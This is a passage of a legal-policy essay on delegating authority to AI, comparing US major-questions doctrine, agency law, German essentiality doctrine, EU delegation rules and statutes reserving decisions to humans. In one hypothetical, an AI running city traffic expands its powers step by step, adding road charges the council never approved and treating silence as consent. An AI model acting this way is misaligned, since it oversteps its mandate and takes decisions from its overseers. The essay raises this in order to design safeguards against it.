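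Gorsuch replies that once constitutional structure counts as context, Barrett's approach is the same as his. Barrett also suspects that they differ only over how much clarity to require. That difference could still decide a case where the natural reading favors the agent but the wording is not express, because Barrett would let the agent act and Gorsuch would not.

Justice Kagan thinks ordinary interpretation is enough. The statute combines nine verbs with eleven kinds of transaction, which makes 99 possible actions, and she finds that none of them raises revenue, apart from the one in dispute. She also applies "a modicum of common sense" about how Congress delegates, since its other tariff statutes all name tariffs and restrict them. Gorsuch says she is applying the major-questions doctrine without naming it, and that she read equally broad words generously in the cases on evictions, vaccines,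 coal and student debt. She answers that whether her method favors officials depends on the statute. Unlike Gorsuch, she would uphold even a very large power if the text and its context supported it.

People can agree on a strict rule and still disagree about what satisfies it. According to Gorsuch, Justice Kavanaugh and the two justices who joined his dissent accepted that the President needed clear authorization for the tariffs, and found it in the same words. A city that tells its AI to act only on "clear authorization" could face the same disagreement.

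### Asking people about the babysitter

Barrett used the example of a babysitter in the 2023 student-debt case to show that people read limits into a broad permission without any legal rule. She thought that a parent who pays for "fun" means an ice cream parlor or a film, and probably not a trip out of town. The parent might show that a trip is acceptable by leaving park tickets on the counter or mentioning a budget of $2,000. It would also matter if the babysitter had taken the children on such trips before, or was their grandparent. Gorsuch, who traced the limit to a norm about delegated authority, observed that the same trip might be fine if one parent left the children with the other.

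Both justices assumed that most people would object to the trip. In *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, Tobia, Walters and Slocum tested this assumption by surveying 500 US residents through Prolific, an online survey service, and analysing 475 of the responses. In their version, the babysitter, Blake or Bridget, stays from Saturday morning to Sunday night. The parent gives the babysitter a card and says, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this ..." Each participant read one of five endings, and the children had fun in all of them. Participants then said whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated how reasonable the babysitter's response was from 1 to 7.

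| What the babysitter did | Participants who saw a violation | Average reasonableness |
|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film to watch together | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played card games and spent nothing | 49% | 5.83 |
| Took the children to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 4.68 |
| Rented a film that only the babysitter watched | 89% | 3.32 |
| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator | 10% | 3.12 |

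Participants thought hiring the alligator was the least reasonable option on the list, but nine in ten said it followed the instruction, so they clearly did not read the instruction as allowing only the most sensible ways of carrying it out. Nearly half objected to the babysitter who spent nothing, probably because the instruction began "Use this credit card". In Barrett's version, the parent hands over the card but does not tell the babysitter to use it, so the experiment's wording may have encouraged participants to accept spending.

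Tobia and colleagues also tested whether people demand clearer wording when more is at stake. They collected 469 usable responses to a story in which a man called Bob says he knows his bank will be open on Saturday. In one version little depends on it, and in the other he and his wife will be in serious trouble if they can't deposit a check in time. The share who agreed that Bob knew fell from 95 percent when the stakes were low to 86 percent when they were high. Participants also read one of four statements of the bank's hours, such as "The bank is closed on Sundays," and said whether it made clear that the bank was open on Saturday. The stakes didn't affect their answers to this question.

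Ilya Somin, a law professor who had defended the doctrine on grounds like Barrett's, concedes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Of Babysitters and Major Questions* that the babysitter result counts against him. But he argues that someone trusted with children for a whole weekend already has wide authority, so the trip adds little. He puts the hotel and tickets at perhaps $200 to $300 and a babysitter's pay at $20 to $25 an hour. Thirty-six hours of work would cost $720 to $900, so the trip would add between a fifth and two fifths to the bill, which is noticeable but hardly comparable to a new national tax. Somin adds that Congress has less reason to trust an agency than a parent has to trust a babysitter, because Congress's political opponents may control the agency after the next election.

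Wurman (2024), in *Importance and Interpretive Questions*, blames the wording of the question. He argues that asking whether the babysitter "violated" an instruction invites a literal answer, and he would have asked whether the best reading of the parent's words included permission for the trip. He adds that the participants had nothing at stake, since neither their children nor their jobs were involved. The data partly support his first point, since answers about violation were more closely correlated with participants' views of the instruction's literal meaning (0.67) than with their views of its purpose (0.49). Someone could think that the babysitter broke no instruction and still doubt that the parent had agreed to a night in a hotel.

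### An AI that reads instructions as people do

Developers train language models on human writing and human ratings, so we might expect a model to pick up people's common sense about borrowed authority. The babysitter study suggests that the model's behavior would depend heavily on which human judgment it learns to predict. A model that predicts whether people would call an action a violation could book the hotel and probably the alligator, while one that predicts what people find reasonable would order pizza. A model trained to avoid violations might spend money needlessly, because so many participants objected to the free card games.

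Participants also judged the babysitter knowing that the children had enjoyed themselves, while an AI has to decide before it knows whether the plan will work. And the participants were strangers to the parent, whereas a city wants its AI to act on what its own council meant.

If the bank study's result holds for other instructions, an AI that reads as ordinary people do will find the city's eight words just as clear when it plans a charge worth 60 million as when it retimes a signal. A city that wants the AI to require plainer words for larger powers can't count on it to read that way by default. The city would have to write the requirement into the mandate as a rule, which is closer to Gorsuch's approach than to Barrett's.

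The city could check this before relying on the AI. It could give the AI the same mandate many times, changing only how much a proposed charge would raise, from 10,000 a year to 1 million and then 60 million. Each time it would ask whether the mandate authorizes the charge and whether the AI would go ahead without consulting the council. If the answers stayed the same at every sum, the AI would be giving no weight to the stakes. The city should also repeat the test with slightly different wording, such as "smooth" for "moving", because an answer that changes with a synonym is unreliable.

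### Express and implied powers

The law of agency offers a more definite test. Justice Joseph Story explained in his 1839 treatise that an agent appointed by a formal document has the powers it grants "in terms", together with whatever is "necessary and proper" for using them. *Common Law Roots of the Major Questions Doctrine* (Robe, 2026) describes this as a distinction between main ("principal") powers and incidental ones. The document must grant main powers expressly but may imply incidental ones. An incidental power must be less important than the main power it serves. It must also be necessary, either because the main power is useless or badly impaired without it, or because the two customarily go together.

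Gorsuch collects old cases that apply this idea. In 1841 an English court held that the manager of a mine could not borrow money on the owners' credit, even in a sudden emergency, because they had not expressly allowed it. In 1870 a Missouri court held that an agent with power to sell casks of whiskey could not promise the buyer that nobody would later seize the whiskey. Judges applied the same idea to public officials. When a British minister had an author's papers seized in the 1760s, Lord Camden ruled against the seizure and said that such a power "ought to be as clear as it is extensive".

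Courts were stricter still about powers that could ruin the principal. In 1815, Massachusetts's highest court refused to infer that a company's agent with express power to buy and sell goods could authorize sub-agents to sign promissory notes in the company's name. One reason was that many sub-agents could then have run up debts that the company had to pay. Later courts inferred a power to borrow only if borrowing was "practically indispensable" to the agent's job.

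American courts still apply this stricter rule to powers of attorney, which are documents that let one person manage another's affairs. Robe notes that a Massachusetts court in 1995 required an explicit grant for any power that could destroy the principal's interests, and that federal courts have required one for gifts. A daughter with a general power over her father's bank account may therefore pay his electricity bill, but she may not give away his savings unless the document explicitly allows gifts.

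How far this history supports the major-questions doctrine is disputed. Wurman treats it as evidence that people usually say so explicitly when they hand over an important decision. He would therefore use importance to resolve an ambiguous text, but would not require express words when the best reading is already plain. He quotes James Madison, who argued in 1791 that Congress had no power to create a national bank. Madison told Congress that the more important a power is, the less likely it is that anyone left it "to construction". Alexander Hamilton disagreed about the bank, but his argument was that creating a corporation was not so important a power.

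Robe claims that judges brought the rule from agency law into public law. He relies mainly on Dillon's Rule, a nineteenth-century doctrine that gives an American city only the powers its state legislature expressly granted, powers implied in those, and powers indispensable to the city's purposes. Judge John Dillon's wording is very close to Story's, but that does not prove he took it from agency law. Barrett accepts that such private-law rules may reflect a convention that helps readers understand a statute, but she denies that they show the Supreme Court ever adopted a strict rule of its own.

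Another difficulty is that a principal power is not quite the same as a major question. The law of agency compares a power with the agent's job, while the major-questions doctrine compares it with the national economy. A year's coal costs a power station a lot of money, but buying it is incidental to running the plant. The mine manager's loan was presumably smaller, yet it needed express permission.

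This mostly helps an AI because the test doesn't need a threshold in money. Buying paint is incidental to marking the roads. The daily charge is a separate power to take money from the public, and that power is larger than any task it might serve. The test is weaker when the mandate states only a goal, since a clever agent can describe almost anything as a means of keeping traffic moving. The AI would then have to ask whether people hired to manage traffic usually have the power to charge drivers.

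### Who can authorize an AI

An AI may receive instructions from the developer that trained it, the business or public body that deploys it, and the people who use it. A clear instruction authorizes a decision only if it comes from someone with the power to make that decision. The developer can build limits into the model, and some developers publish rules about whose instructions take priority, but a developer can't authorize a charge on the city's drivers. If the council kept that decision for itself, the commissioner can't authorize the charge either, even with a message as clear as "Yes, introduce the charge."

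The person using the AI sometimes has more authority than the business running it. Suppose a shop's AI may give refunds of up to 50. A customer can't raise that limit by saying she has permission, because the money belongs to the shop. But only she can authorize the AI to spend money from her own account. The AI therefore needs a record of who may authorize which kind of decision, in addition to a general ranking of whom to obey.

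The council's own power may also be doubtful. Gorsuch describes an 1857 case about Cahaba, Alabama, a town whose charter let it license liquor sellers. The town charged $1,000 for a license and eventually imprisoned a man who had not paid the fine for selling without one. The court held that such a high fee amounted to a ban, which the charter did not expressly authorize. An American city under Dillon's Rule could face the same objection if it charged drivers without clear authority from its state, and it could not give an AI a power it lacked.

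### Silence and past tolerance

Principals often learn what an agent is doing and say nothing, which the agent may take as approval. The government made a similar argument in *Learning Resources*. In 1975 a court had upheld President Nixon's import surcharge under an older statute, and two years later Congress used the same words in the statute President Trump relied on. The government inferred that Congress had accepted the court's interpretation. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that Congress adopts a judicial reading only when that reading is "well-settled", and that a single limited ruling by a specialized court did not meet that standard.

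Barrett gives past conduct more weight in her example, since earlier trips with the same children would make the amusement park trip easier to defend. The two positions are compatible if tolerance counts only when the principal knew about the earlier conduct and could easily have stopped it, and the new conduct is of the same kind. Suppose the AI has closed a shopping street on ten weekends, and the council has discussed a report on each closure without objecting. The AI can reasonably treat an eleventh closure as permitted, but the earlier closures aren't evidence that it may charge drivers. If the councillors never read the reports, their silence isn't evidence that they approved of the closures.

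An AI could also expand its authority in small steps. It might charge ten cents to cross one bridge, then fifty cents to enter a few streets, and then four dollars a day for the whole centre. Each step would look much like the one before, and the council would never consider the full scheme as a single proposal. The city can prevent this by stating in the mandate that no past practice authorizes a charge, however long the council has tolerated it. The mandate should also state that if the AI asks for a power and gets no reply, the request is denied.

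### Wording that would permit the charge

The city's eight words would probably not authorize decision D under any of the three approaches. They don't mention charges, and even Kagan would ask whether a council normally grants such a power in a phrase about keeping traffic moving.

Suppose the council added, "The AI may use pricing to reduce traffic in the centre." The three justices might now disagree, although none of them has ruled on anything like this. Gorsuch could object that "pricing" might cover only parking fees and that the council had not clearly authorized anything more. Barrett could look at context outside the sentence, and would probably find the charge authorized if the council's budget for that year already included 60 million in expected revenue from drivers. Kagan would read the sentence together with the rest of the mandate. Pricing would fit better if the mandate also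 listed parking fees and permits than if it listed only signal timings and road markings.

A clause that should satisfy all three might read:

> The AI may set, change and collect a daily charge of up to 4 on each car driven into the centre. It may put the charge into effect without a further council vote once it has published the amount for 30 days. This clause overrides the ban on charges in clause 4.

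The clause names the power and follows the American tariff statutes in setting a maximum and a procedure. At the full rate, 15 million paid entries a year would raise the 60 million in decision D. The words "without a further vote" give the AI decision authority, which it might otherwise have to infer from "set". The council's second draft told the AI not to charge anyone for using a street, so the last sentence is there to keep the AI from having to choose between two clear but contradictory clauses. The AI would need separate authorization to spend the proceeds.

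## Reserving essential decisions in Germany and the European Union

With a clause like that, the council could leave the daily charge to the AI. American doctrine is less likely to cover the face-recognition cameras in decision E, because they are cheap and the city could present them as an upgrade to its ordinary traffic cameras. A judge looking for a vast new power might see nothing major in them. German judges start with a measure's effect on fundamental rights, and by that standard the cameras may be the most serious item on the AI's list.

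### What parliament must decide itself

In nineteenth-century Germany, a monarch's officials needed a statute before they could interfere with a citizen's liberty or property. The rule did not apply to schools or prisons, which officials ran under their own regulations, until the Federal Constitutional Court extended it to them in the 1970s. In 1972, in a case about a prison that had stopped a prisoner's letter under regulations no parliament had passed, the court held that only a statute may restrict prisoners' fundamental rights. In 1977 it held that a state parliament must decide whether schools teach sex education, because the lessons affect parents' right to bring up their children. Lessons that only convey biological facts did not need a statute.

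Under the resulting rule, which lawyers call the essentiality doctrine, parliament must make the essential decisions itself and set them out in enough detail. If a statute said only that schools may teach sex education "as the ministry thinks fit", parliament would have voted on the subject but left most of the decision to the ministry.

Under Article 80 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, a statute that lets ministers make binding rules, called ordinances, must fix the content, purpose and extent of that power. Its drafters remembered the Enabling Act of 1933, by which parliament had let Hitler's government make laws on its own. A minister may pass the power on only if the statute allows it. The US Constitution has no comparable clause.

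### The reactor at Kalkar

The leading case on how much detail parliament must write into a statute concerned a nuclear power station at Kalkar. In 1972 officials approved the first stage of a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce plutonium as it runs, and the owner of a nearby farm sued. The Atomic Energy Act required operators to take every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", but an administrative court thought such a dangerous technology needed more concrete criteria. The Constitutional Court upheld the Act in August 1978, and *Kalkar Case 1* (Kommers, 1997) translates the main passages of its ruling.

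The judges agreed that allowing nuclear power was an essential decision because it had far-reaching effects on citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions. To decide whether a matter needs a statute, they look at its subject matter and the "intensity" of the regulation, mainly with fundamental rights in mind. They use similar criteria to decide how much the statute must contain. But parliament had already chosen nuclear power by passing the Act, and the judges did not require it to declare separately that it accepted the risks of this type of reactor.

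The judges also accepted the Atomic Energy Act's open wording. A statute that refers to "generally recognized technical rules" is easy to apply, because officials can ask what most practitioners think, but those rules lag behind new technology. A reference to the "state of the art" keeps up better but is harder to verify. The Act went further and tied safety to current science. The judges thought a fixed safety standard would have protected people less as knowledge improved.

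A city could likewise tell its AI to follow the best current evidence on pedestrian safety. Someone other than the AI would then need to be able to check what the evidence supports, as officials and courts could in the Kalkar case.

The Court denied that parliament has a monopoly on important decisions. The Basic Law leaves some of them to others, such as the chancellor's power to set general policy. The Court also warned that parliament may have to reconsider an essential decision if unforeseen developments call it into question. Kalkar was a prototype, so a decision on using breeder reactors on an industrial scale could wait until the 1990s. That decision never came, because Germany abandoned the finished reactor in 1991 without running it.

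### Emission budgets and lockdowns

In March 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled on the Climate Change Act of 2019, in which parliament had set yearly limits on greenhouse gas emissions up to 2030 and required the federal government to set the later limits by ordinance in 2025. The Court reasoned that because almost everything people do still causes some emissions, whoever divides the remaining emissions between the years also decides how much freedom people will have in each of them. Generous limits before 2030 could leave so little for afterwards that the state would have to impose drastic restrictions.

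Parliament therefore had to set the later amounts itself, or at least set the criteria for calculating them. The Act required the Bundestag, the federal parliament, to consent to the ordinance, but the Court did not accept consent as a substitute for legislation, which exposes a decision to public debate. Parliament amended the Act within months to add a reduction target for each year from 2031 to 2040. A council that only approves what its AI has drafted could face the same objection.

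The pandemic raised the opposite difficulty, because nobody had planned for it. Germany's Infection Protection Act had a general clause allowing "necessary protective measures", and in spring 2020 the states relied on it to close shops and restrict whom people could meet. The American justices who rejected the CDC's eviction ban doubted that a similar phrase covered the ban. German critics mostly argued that parliament had to name restrictions this severe, even if the clause was broad enough to cover them.

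Defenders answered that legislators write general clauses for dangers they can't foresee. Several courts accepted the clause for a transitional period, which put pressure on parliament to act. In November 2020, parliament listed the permitted measures and set conditions for them. Two years later, the Federal Administrative Court held that the general clause had been a sufficient basis in the first weeks, but it rejected a Bavarian rule on leaving home as disproportionate. For an AI, this reasoning supports a narrow emergency power that lapses unless the council confirms it.

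### Searching police files by machine

In 2017 the police in Hesse bought Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir that links databases officers previously had to search separately. Hesse's parliament passed a statute to cover it in 2018, and Hamburg's adopted nearly the same wording a year later. Both statutes let the police analyse stored data in "justified individual cases" to prevent serious crimes. Complainants could challenge the statutes directly, without showing that the police had searched their data, because people rarely learn of secret surveillance, as Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer on several such cases, explains in *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026).

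The complaints succeeded in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* judgment of 16 February 2023. By then 2,099 people in Hesse had access to the program and used it in about 14,000 cases a year. The program drew on a case-management system that held data on accident witnesses and people who had reported crimes. The police could also add records of the phones near a particular mast, and one request produced around 100,000 pieces of data. The interior ministry told the judges that nobody in the case files was "uninvolved" in the police sense.

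The Federal Constitutional Court treated automated analysis of police data as a separate interference with the right to control one's personal data, even though, as Hesse's legislators stressed, the police had obtained the data lawfully. Existing limits on reusing data date from a time when people did most of the reviewing and linking, so the work involved restricted what the police could learn. Software removes that obstacle and can assemble a profile of someone's movements, habits and relationships. Automating a task that officials already perform by hand may therefore require a new decision by parliament.

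The judges did not forbid such analysis. They gave legislatures a choice between a strict condition for using it and strict limits on how it works. If a statute leaves the data and methods almost unrestricted, the police may use the program only when specific facts point to a danger to something as important as life, liberty or the security of the state. If parliament wants to let them use it earlier, it must restrict the data and the methods enough to make the intrusion much less serious. The Court then divided the work of writing those restrictions:

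| Matter | What parliament must settle | What it may leave to the administration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | Which datasets the program may include, and how far automatically | More detailed criteria, if parliament provides for them in delegated rules |
| Data from severe intrusions | A ban on using data from bugged homes and remote computer searches for early prevention, and conditions for using other such data | How to label or separate the data |
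| Access | That only specific, qualified officers may use the program, and on what grounds | Technical details of access |
| Methods | A ban on self-learning systems, and basic limits on automation, open-ended searches and ratings of individuals | The detailed design of the analysis |

The administration may fill in technical rules because they need frequent updating, but it must state them in general terms, document them and publish them. Judges usually make a vague statute more precise over time as people challenge official decisions in court, but this hardly happens when the people affected don't know about the decisions. Publication lets data protection officers check the rules instead. Court challenges would be similarly rare if an AI made thousands of small decisions that residents never noticed.

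### Self-learning systems and unused powers

The judges were particularly concerned about self-learning systems. Such a system can refine a police profile or create a new one, and its results may become so hard to trace that neither an affected person nor an official can find an error. The judges also mentioned discrimination and the risk that outsiders could secretly manipulate software supplied by private companies or foreign states.

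If parliament wants to permit police analysis before there is an identifiable danger, the statute must exclude these systems. In other cases, the police may use them, but only with special procedural safeguards. The judgment does not list those safeguards because the complainants had not properly raised the point.

Hamburg's legislators had tried to exclude self-learning systems by replacing "data analysis" with "data interpretation", but the judges saw no significant difference between the terms. Hamburg had not used its power, and the judges heard that Hesse used only part of what its statute allowed. They still assessed both statutes by the interferences that were "legally possible", including any that only later technology would make feasible.

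In *Consumers' Research*, by contrast, Justice Kagan took some reassurance from how little the FCC's spending had grown. The German approach penalizes officials who have used a broad power carefully, but it suits an AI's mandate. An updated model may be able to do things under the same instructions that the old one could not. Under the German standard, the city would have to ask what its instructions to the model permit, even if the current model has never done anything alarming.

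Hesse's police also said they examined the circumstances of each case before using the program. The judges replied that the law had to set out this practice. They voided the Hamburg provision immediately and let Hesse use its own, under strict conditions, until September 2023 at the latest.

### Police laws after the judgment

Legislatures have since written longer statutes, but whether they have made the essential decisions themselves is disputed. GFF, the civil-rights group behind several of the complaints, describes two pending challenges in its overview *Information and resources on automated data analysis*. It argues that Hesse's new law again leaves essential rules to the police, and says that Bavaria's police used their version of the program for at least a year without any legal basis.

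North Rhine-Westphalia changed its position on self-learning systems the most. According to *Automatisierte Datenanalyse in NRW*, an article from the news site Netzpolitik, the state had defended its statute by stressing that the police would not use AI. The amended law permits self-learning systems and lets the police use data to train AI. Bettina Gayk, the state's data protection commissioner, doubts that it is constitutional and says that legislators ignored her objections. In February 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear GFF's 2022 complaint, so it has not ruled on whether the new safeguards suffice.

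Federal bills from 2026 show how specific such a statute can be. According to Deutscher Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026), investigators may now compare a suspect's face with pictures on the internet only by hand. The government's proposal would let software do this for serious offences if other methods are much harder or hopeless. A prosecutor would normally have to order the search, and live images would be excluded. A companion proposal would allow data analysis across separate investigations. In October, Deutscher Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the data analysis powers as planned.

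Several scholars think the legislatures have done too little. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, point out that the Court explained at length how to make data analysis less intrusive, especially by limiting the datasets, and that legislators have hardly used its advice. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects that the police merge data on suspects, victims and witnesses into a permanent pool before anyone runs a search. He considers the statutes unconstitutional because they set neither a storage period nor a threshold for inclusion. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, finds that the federal bills do not answer questions about human control, discrimination and legal protection.

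Parliament has meanwhile authorized something close to decision E. CILIP's *Neues Bundespolizeigesetz in Kraft getreten* (2026) reports that a new Federal Police Act took effect on 28 October 2026, with express powers to use pattern recognition and real-time face recognition. The governing coalition added these powers at the last minute. Jennissen, a critic of the new police laws, writes in *KI für alle* (2026) that the amendment on monitoring people's behavior came a few days before the summer recess, without serious political debate. Parliament voted and named the powers, which satisfies the formal part of the doctrine. But the Court valued legislation partly because it brings public debate, and a hurried amendment allows very little.

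### Essential elements in EU law

The European Union's treaties contain a similar rule. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, usually pass EU legislation together. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, they must settle the essential elements in the legislation itself, but they can authorize the Commission, the EU's executive, to supplement or amend "non-essential elements". They must state the objectives, content, scope and duration of this power, and they may keep a right to revoke it or to block a particular measure.

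In *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10), the EU's Court of Justice explained what can make an element essential. It decided the case in 2012 under an older procedure with the same restriction. The Council had adopted rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency, and treated them as additional detail for an existing law on border surveillance. The rules let guards stop, search and seize ships, apprehend the people on board and take them to a country outside the EU.

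The judges annulled the rules for two reasons. Giving guards such powers required political choices between conflicting interests, and those choices belong to the legislature. The powers could also interfere so deeply with fundamental rights that the legislature had to be involved. The judges added that legislators may not simply declare an element non-essential, because the classification must rest on objective factors a court can review. The judges kept the rules in force until the legislature replaced them, so that patrols could continue.

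Neither reason depends on cost or on the number of people affected. The first is broader than the second, because legislators also make political choices that don't seriously affect anyone's fundamental rights, such as how to divide a budget between regions. An AI that must leave all political choices to the council would therefore have to stop more often than one that must leave only serious interferences with rights to it.

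### How much discretion an agency may have

Another EU rule limits the discretion of bodies outside the main institutions. In *Meroni* (1958), the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community had let two private bodies run a system of levies on scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that the executive could delegate only clearly defined executive powers that a court can review against objective criteria. The executive could not delegate discretion wide enough to amount to making economic policy, because the delegate's choices would then replace its own.

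The Court loosened this limit in 2014, in a case about short selling (C-270/12). Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. An EU regulation lets the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, ban the practice when it threatens financial markets. The United Kingdom, then a member state, argued that deciding when a threat justifies a ban involves the kind of discretion that *Meroni* forbids delegating.

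The judges upheld the power because the regulation confined it. ESMA may act only if the threat has effects across borders and national authorities have not dealt with it adequately. It must consult another EU body and consider specified effects on the market, and a ban expires after three months unless ESMA renews it. The judges also noted that ESMA, unlike the bodies in *Meroni*, is a public body created by the EU legislature. They said they were applying the *Meroni* test, but ESMA has to exercise judgment, so the ruling makes it easier to give an agency discretion within firm limits.

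A city could set similar limits on an AI's power to close streets, including a condition for using it, a duty to consult the commissioner and an expiry date. ESMA's status as a public body does less to support giving an AI such power, since an AI is not an institution that anyone can sue or call before a committee.

### Rights or size

Judges in both countries consider more than one factor but weigh them differently. Every measure that the American justices rejected as major was large and novel. German judges give most weight to how deeply a measure affects fundamental rights, and they have said that political controversy does not by itself make a matter essential. In 1998 the Constitutional Court held that schools could adopt a spelling reform without a special statute, even though the reform affected everyone who writes German and had caused a bitter national argument. A ministry likewise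 sets Germany's general urban speed limit of 50 km/h by ordinance, although the limit affects nearly every driver.

The result for Decision E is almost the opposite. The cameras would cost little, but they would record where identifiable people go, including many who have given the city no reason to watch them. The city could make them less intrusive. In the 2023 judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court looked more favorably on systems that finish each comparison in seconds and take no further action on people who don't match. Even so, the decision to identify everyone on the street would be more than a technical detail of traffic management.

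German law would also require more than clear authorization. A clause stating that "the AI may install and operate face-recognition cameras" would probably satisfy Justice Gorsuch. A German judge would still ask whom the AI may use the cameras to find, on what grounds, and how long the city may keep the data. A council vote might not be enough either, because German law treats a city council as part of the administration. The city would need a statute from a state or federal parliament to interfere so seriously with people's rights.

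Like the American nondelegation doctrine, but unlike the major-questions doctrine, the essentiality doctrine places a duty on the legislature, which must make the essential decisions itself. If it leaves them to others, the statute is invalid. If a city council gave an AI an incomplete mandate, the German approach would put the council at fault, even if the AI had followed the mandate faithfully.

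A test based on rights would not stop an AI from committing the whole 40 million to a bad contract, because such a contract need not restrict anyone's rights. The Basic Law covers public money separately by requiring parliament to pass the budget as a statute, so a city that copied only the essentiality doctrine would still need a rule about spending.

### Is "essential" circular?

German lawyers have long joked that a matter is essential if the Constitutional Court thinks it is. In *Kalkar*, the Court named subject matter and intensity as criteria but gave no way to measure either. The reference to fundamental rights narrows the test less than it seems to, because the Basic Law protects a general freedom to do as one likes, which the Court applied in 1980 to feeding pigeons. If every effect on a fundamental right made a decision essential, parliament itself would have to decide whether people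 may feed pigeons. Judges therefore have to decide how serious an effect is, and critics doubt that the word "essential" helps them do so.

One reply is that "essential" describes the kind of procedure a decision needs. The climate order fits this view, since the Court wanted parliament to settle the later emission limits in public. The view gives a reason to reserve a decision, but people can disagree about which questions need public debate as easily as about which are essential.

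A better reply is that judges have broken intensity down into features that other people can check. In the 2023 judgment they asked how many people a measure affects, whether those people gave any cause for it, whether it is secret, how much it reveals about them and whether they can realistically go to court. They also considered how often the software makes mistakes. Two people could agree on most of these points about decision E without first agreeing on what "essential" means.

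The features help to rank measures, but they don't show exactly where parliament's duty begins. Pfeffer (2026) observes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that many constitutional limits on police data analysis are still unsettled more than three years after the judgment. German courts can settle some of them case by case, but a city's AI might face a hard case before they do. An instruction to leave "essential" decisions to the council would then give it very little guidance. The council could instead tell it to stop whenever a measure would identify individuals, operate without their knowledge or restrict people who have given no cause for it.

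## Naming reserved decisions in legislation

A council that tells its AI to stop before identifying anyone has named a specific reserved decision instead of relying on a general test. Legislatures have done the same in several fields, naming decisions that officials or firms may not leave to a machine or a contractor. Their reasons and penalties differ.

| Rule | What makes a decision reserved | Who must decide | Consequence of a breach |
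|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: section 35a, Administrative Procedure Act | Discretion, or no legal provision permitting automation | An official | A court can annul the decision |
| EU: Article 22, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A serious effect on a person | A human, with some exceptions | Compensation, and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| US: inherently governmental functions | Sovereign power | A federal employee | No fixed penalty |
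| US: policy on nuclear weapons | Irreversible harm (implied) | The President, with people carrying out the order | None |
| California: SB 1120 | Refusal of medical care | A doctor or other qualified professional | Administrative penalties; a wilful breach by a health plan is a crime |
| California: SB 947 | Dismissal or discipline at work | The employer, after a human check | $500 per violation |

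### Decisions without discretion

Section 35a of Germany's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, as reproduced by LexMea, lets officials fully automate an administrative act on two conditions. A legal provision must permit it, and the decision must involve neither *Ermessen*, a choice about what to do once the facts are clear, nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*, leeway in judging whether the facts meet a legal standard. Software could therefore calculate a fee from a fixed scale, but not decide whether a street festival deserves a permit.

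The first condition also covers cases nobody foresaw, because an official has to decide whenever no provision permits automation. The two California laws, by contrast, do not stop a machine from making a decision that the legislature forgot to name.

Most German states have copied section 35a, but tax and social security law follow a looser rule. According to Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, officials in those fields may choose whether to automate a decision, unless the individual case calls for a person to handle it. That arrangement depends on somebody noticing the unusual case. When it adopted its own section 35a, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2021) required officials who use automation to consider relevant facts that a person reports and that the automated process would miss. For example, a driver could report that the car had been stolen before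 the fee fell due.

### Contractors and nuclear weapons

The US government relies heavily on contractors, but a 1998 statute defines some work as "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must do it. That wording is about as circular as "essential". A 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office made the definition easier to use by adding a list of examples, such as commanding troops, conducting foreign relations and deciding the content of regulations. The list also includes collecting taxes and fees, except for simple, predetermined charges at places like national parks.

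The letter also covers contractors who claim only to give advice. A contractor may develop options for an official, but its work must not be so extensive, or so close to the final product, that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision. Because the rule governs contracts, it would apply to a vendor that ran a benefits system for the government, but not clearly to the same software on an agency's own computers.

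Agencies have not always complied. In 1991 Congress's audit office reviewed service contracts and reported that some contractors appeared to be performing inherently governmental functions. The 1998 statute lets firms and federal employees challenge the inventories in which agencies classify their work, but it sets no penalty for an official who gives such functions to a contractor.

In the defense authorization act of December 2024, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act gives no reason for the principle, but the obvious one is that nobody can recall a warhead or undo its effects. The act also sets no penalty for violations, and outsiders can hardly check whether the government follows a policy on secret systems. A 2023 bill that Congress did not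 pass would have gone further by barring federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

The 2024 wording protects the last step better than the steps before it. An AI could still analyse radar data and report an attack to a President who may have only minutes to respond.

### Refusing treatment in California

Health plans in California often review a doctor's request before they agree to pay. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), an AI "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care for reasons based "in whole or in part" on medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must consider the individual patient and decide whether the care is medically necessary.

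Because the statute includes the words "in whole or in part", a plan can't defend a machine's refusal by adding an administrative reason to the medical one. The statute also makes breaches fairly easy to detect. A written refusal to a doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so an auditor can look for refusals without a name.

The statute is less clear about approvals. The ban covers only denying, delaying and modifying, and an older clause lets ordinary staff approve requests, which suggests that an AI may approve them too. But the sentence after the ban reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to a professional, and an approval could count as one. Letting an AI approve requests makes sense if the purpose is to protect patients from wrongful refusals, but it doesn't protect them from unnecessary operations.

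A professional's name on a refusal letter doesn't prove that the professional considered the case. California required a professional to make these refusals even before its law mentioned AI, and other states had similar rules. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures and that patients had already received the care. The California statute also covers reviews after treatment, but it sets no minimum time for considering a case.

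### Firing workers in California

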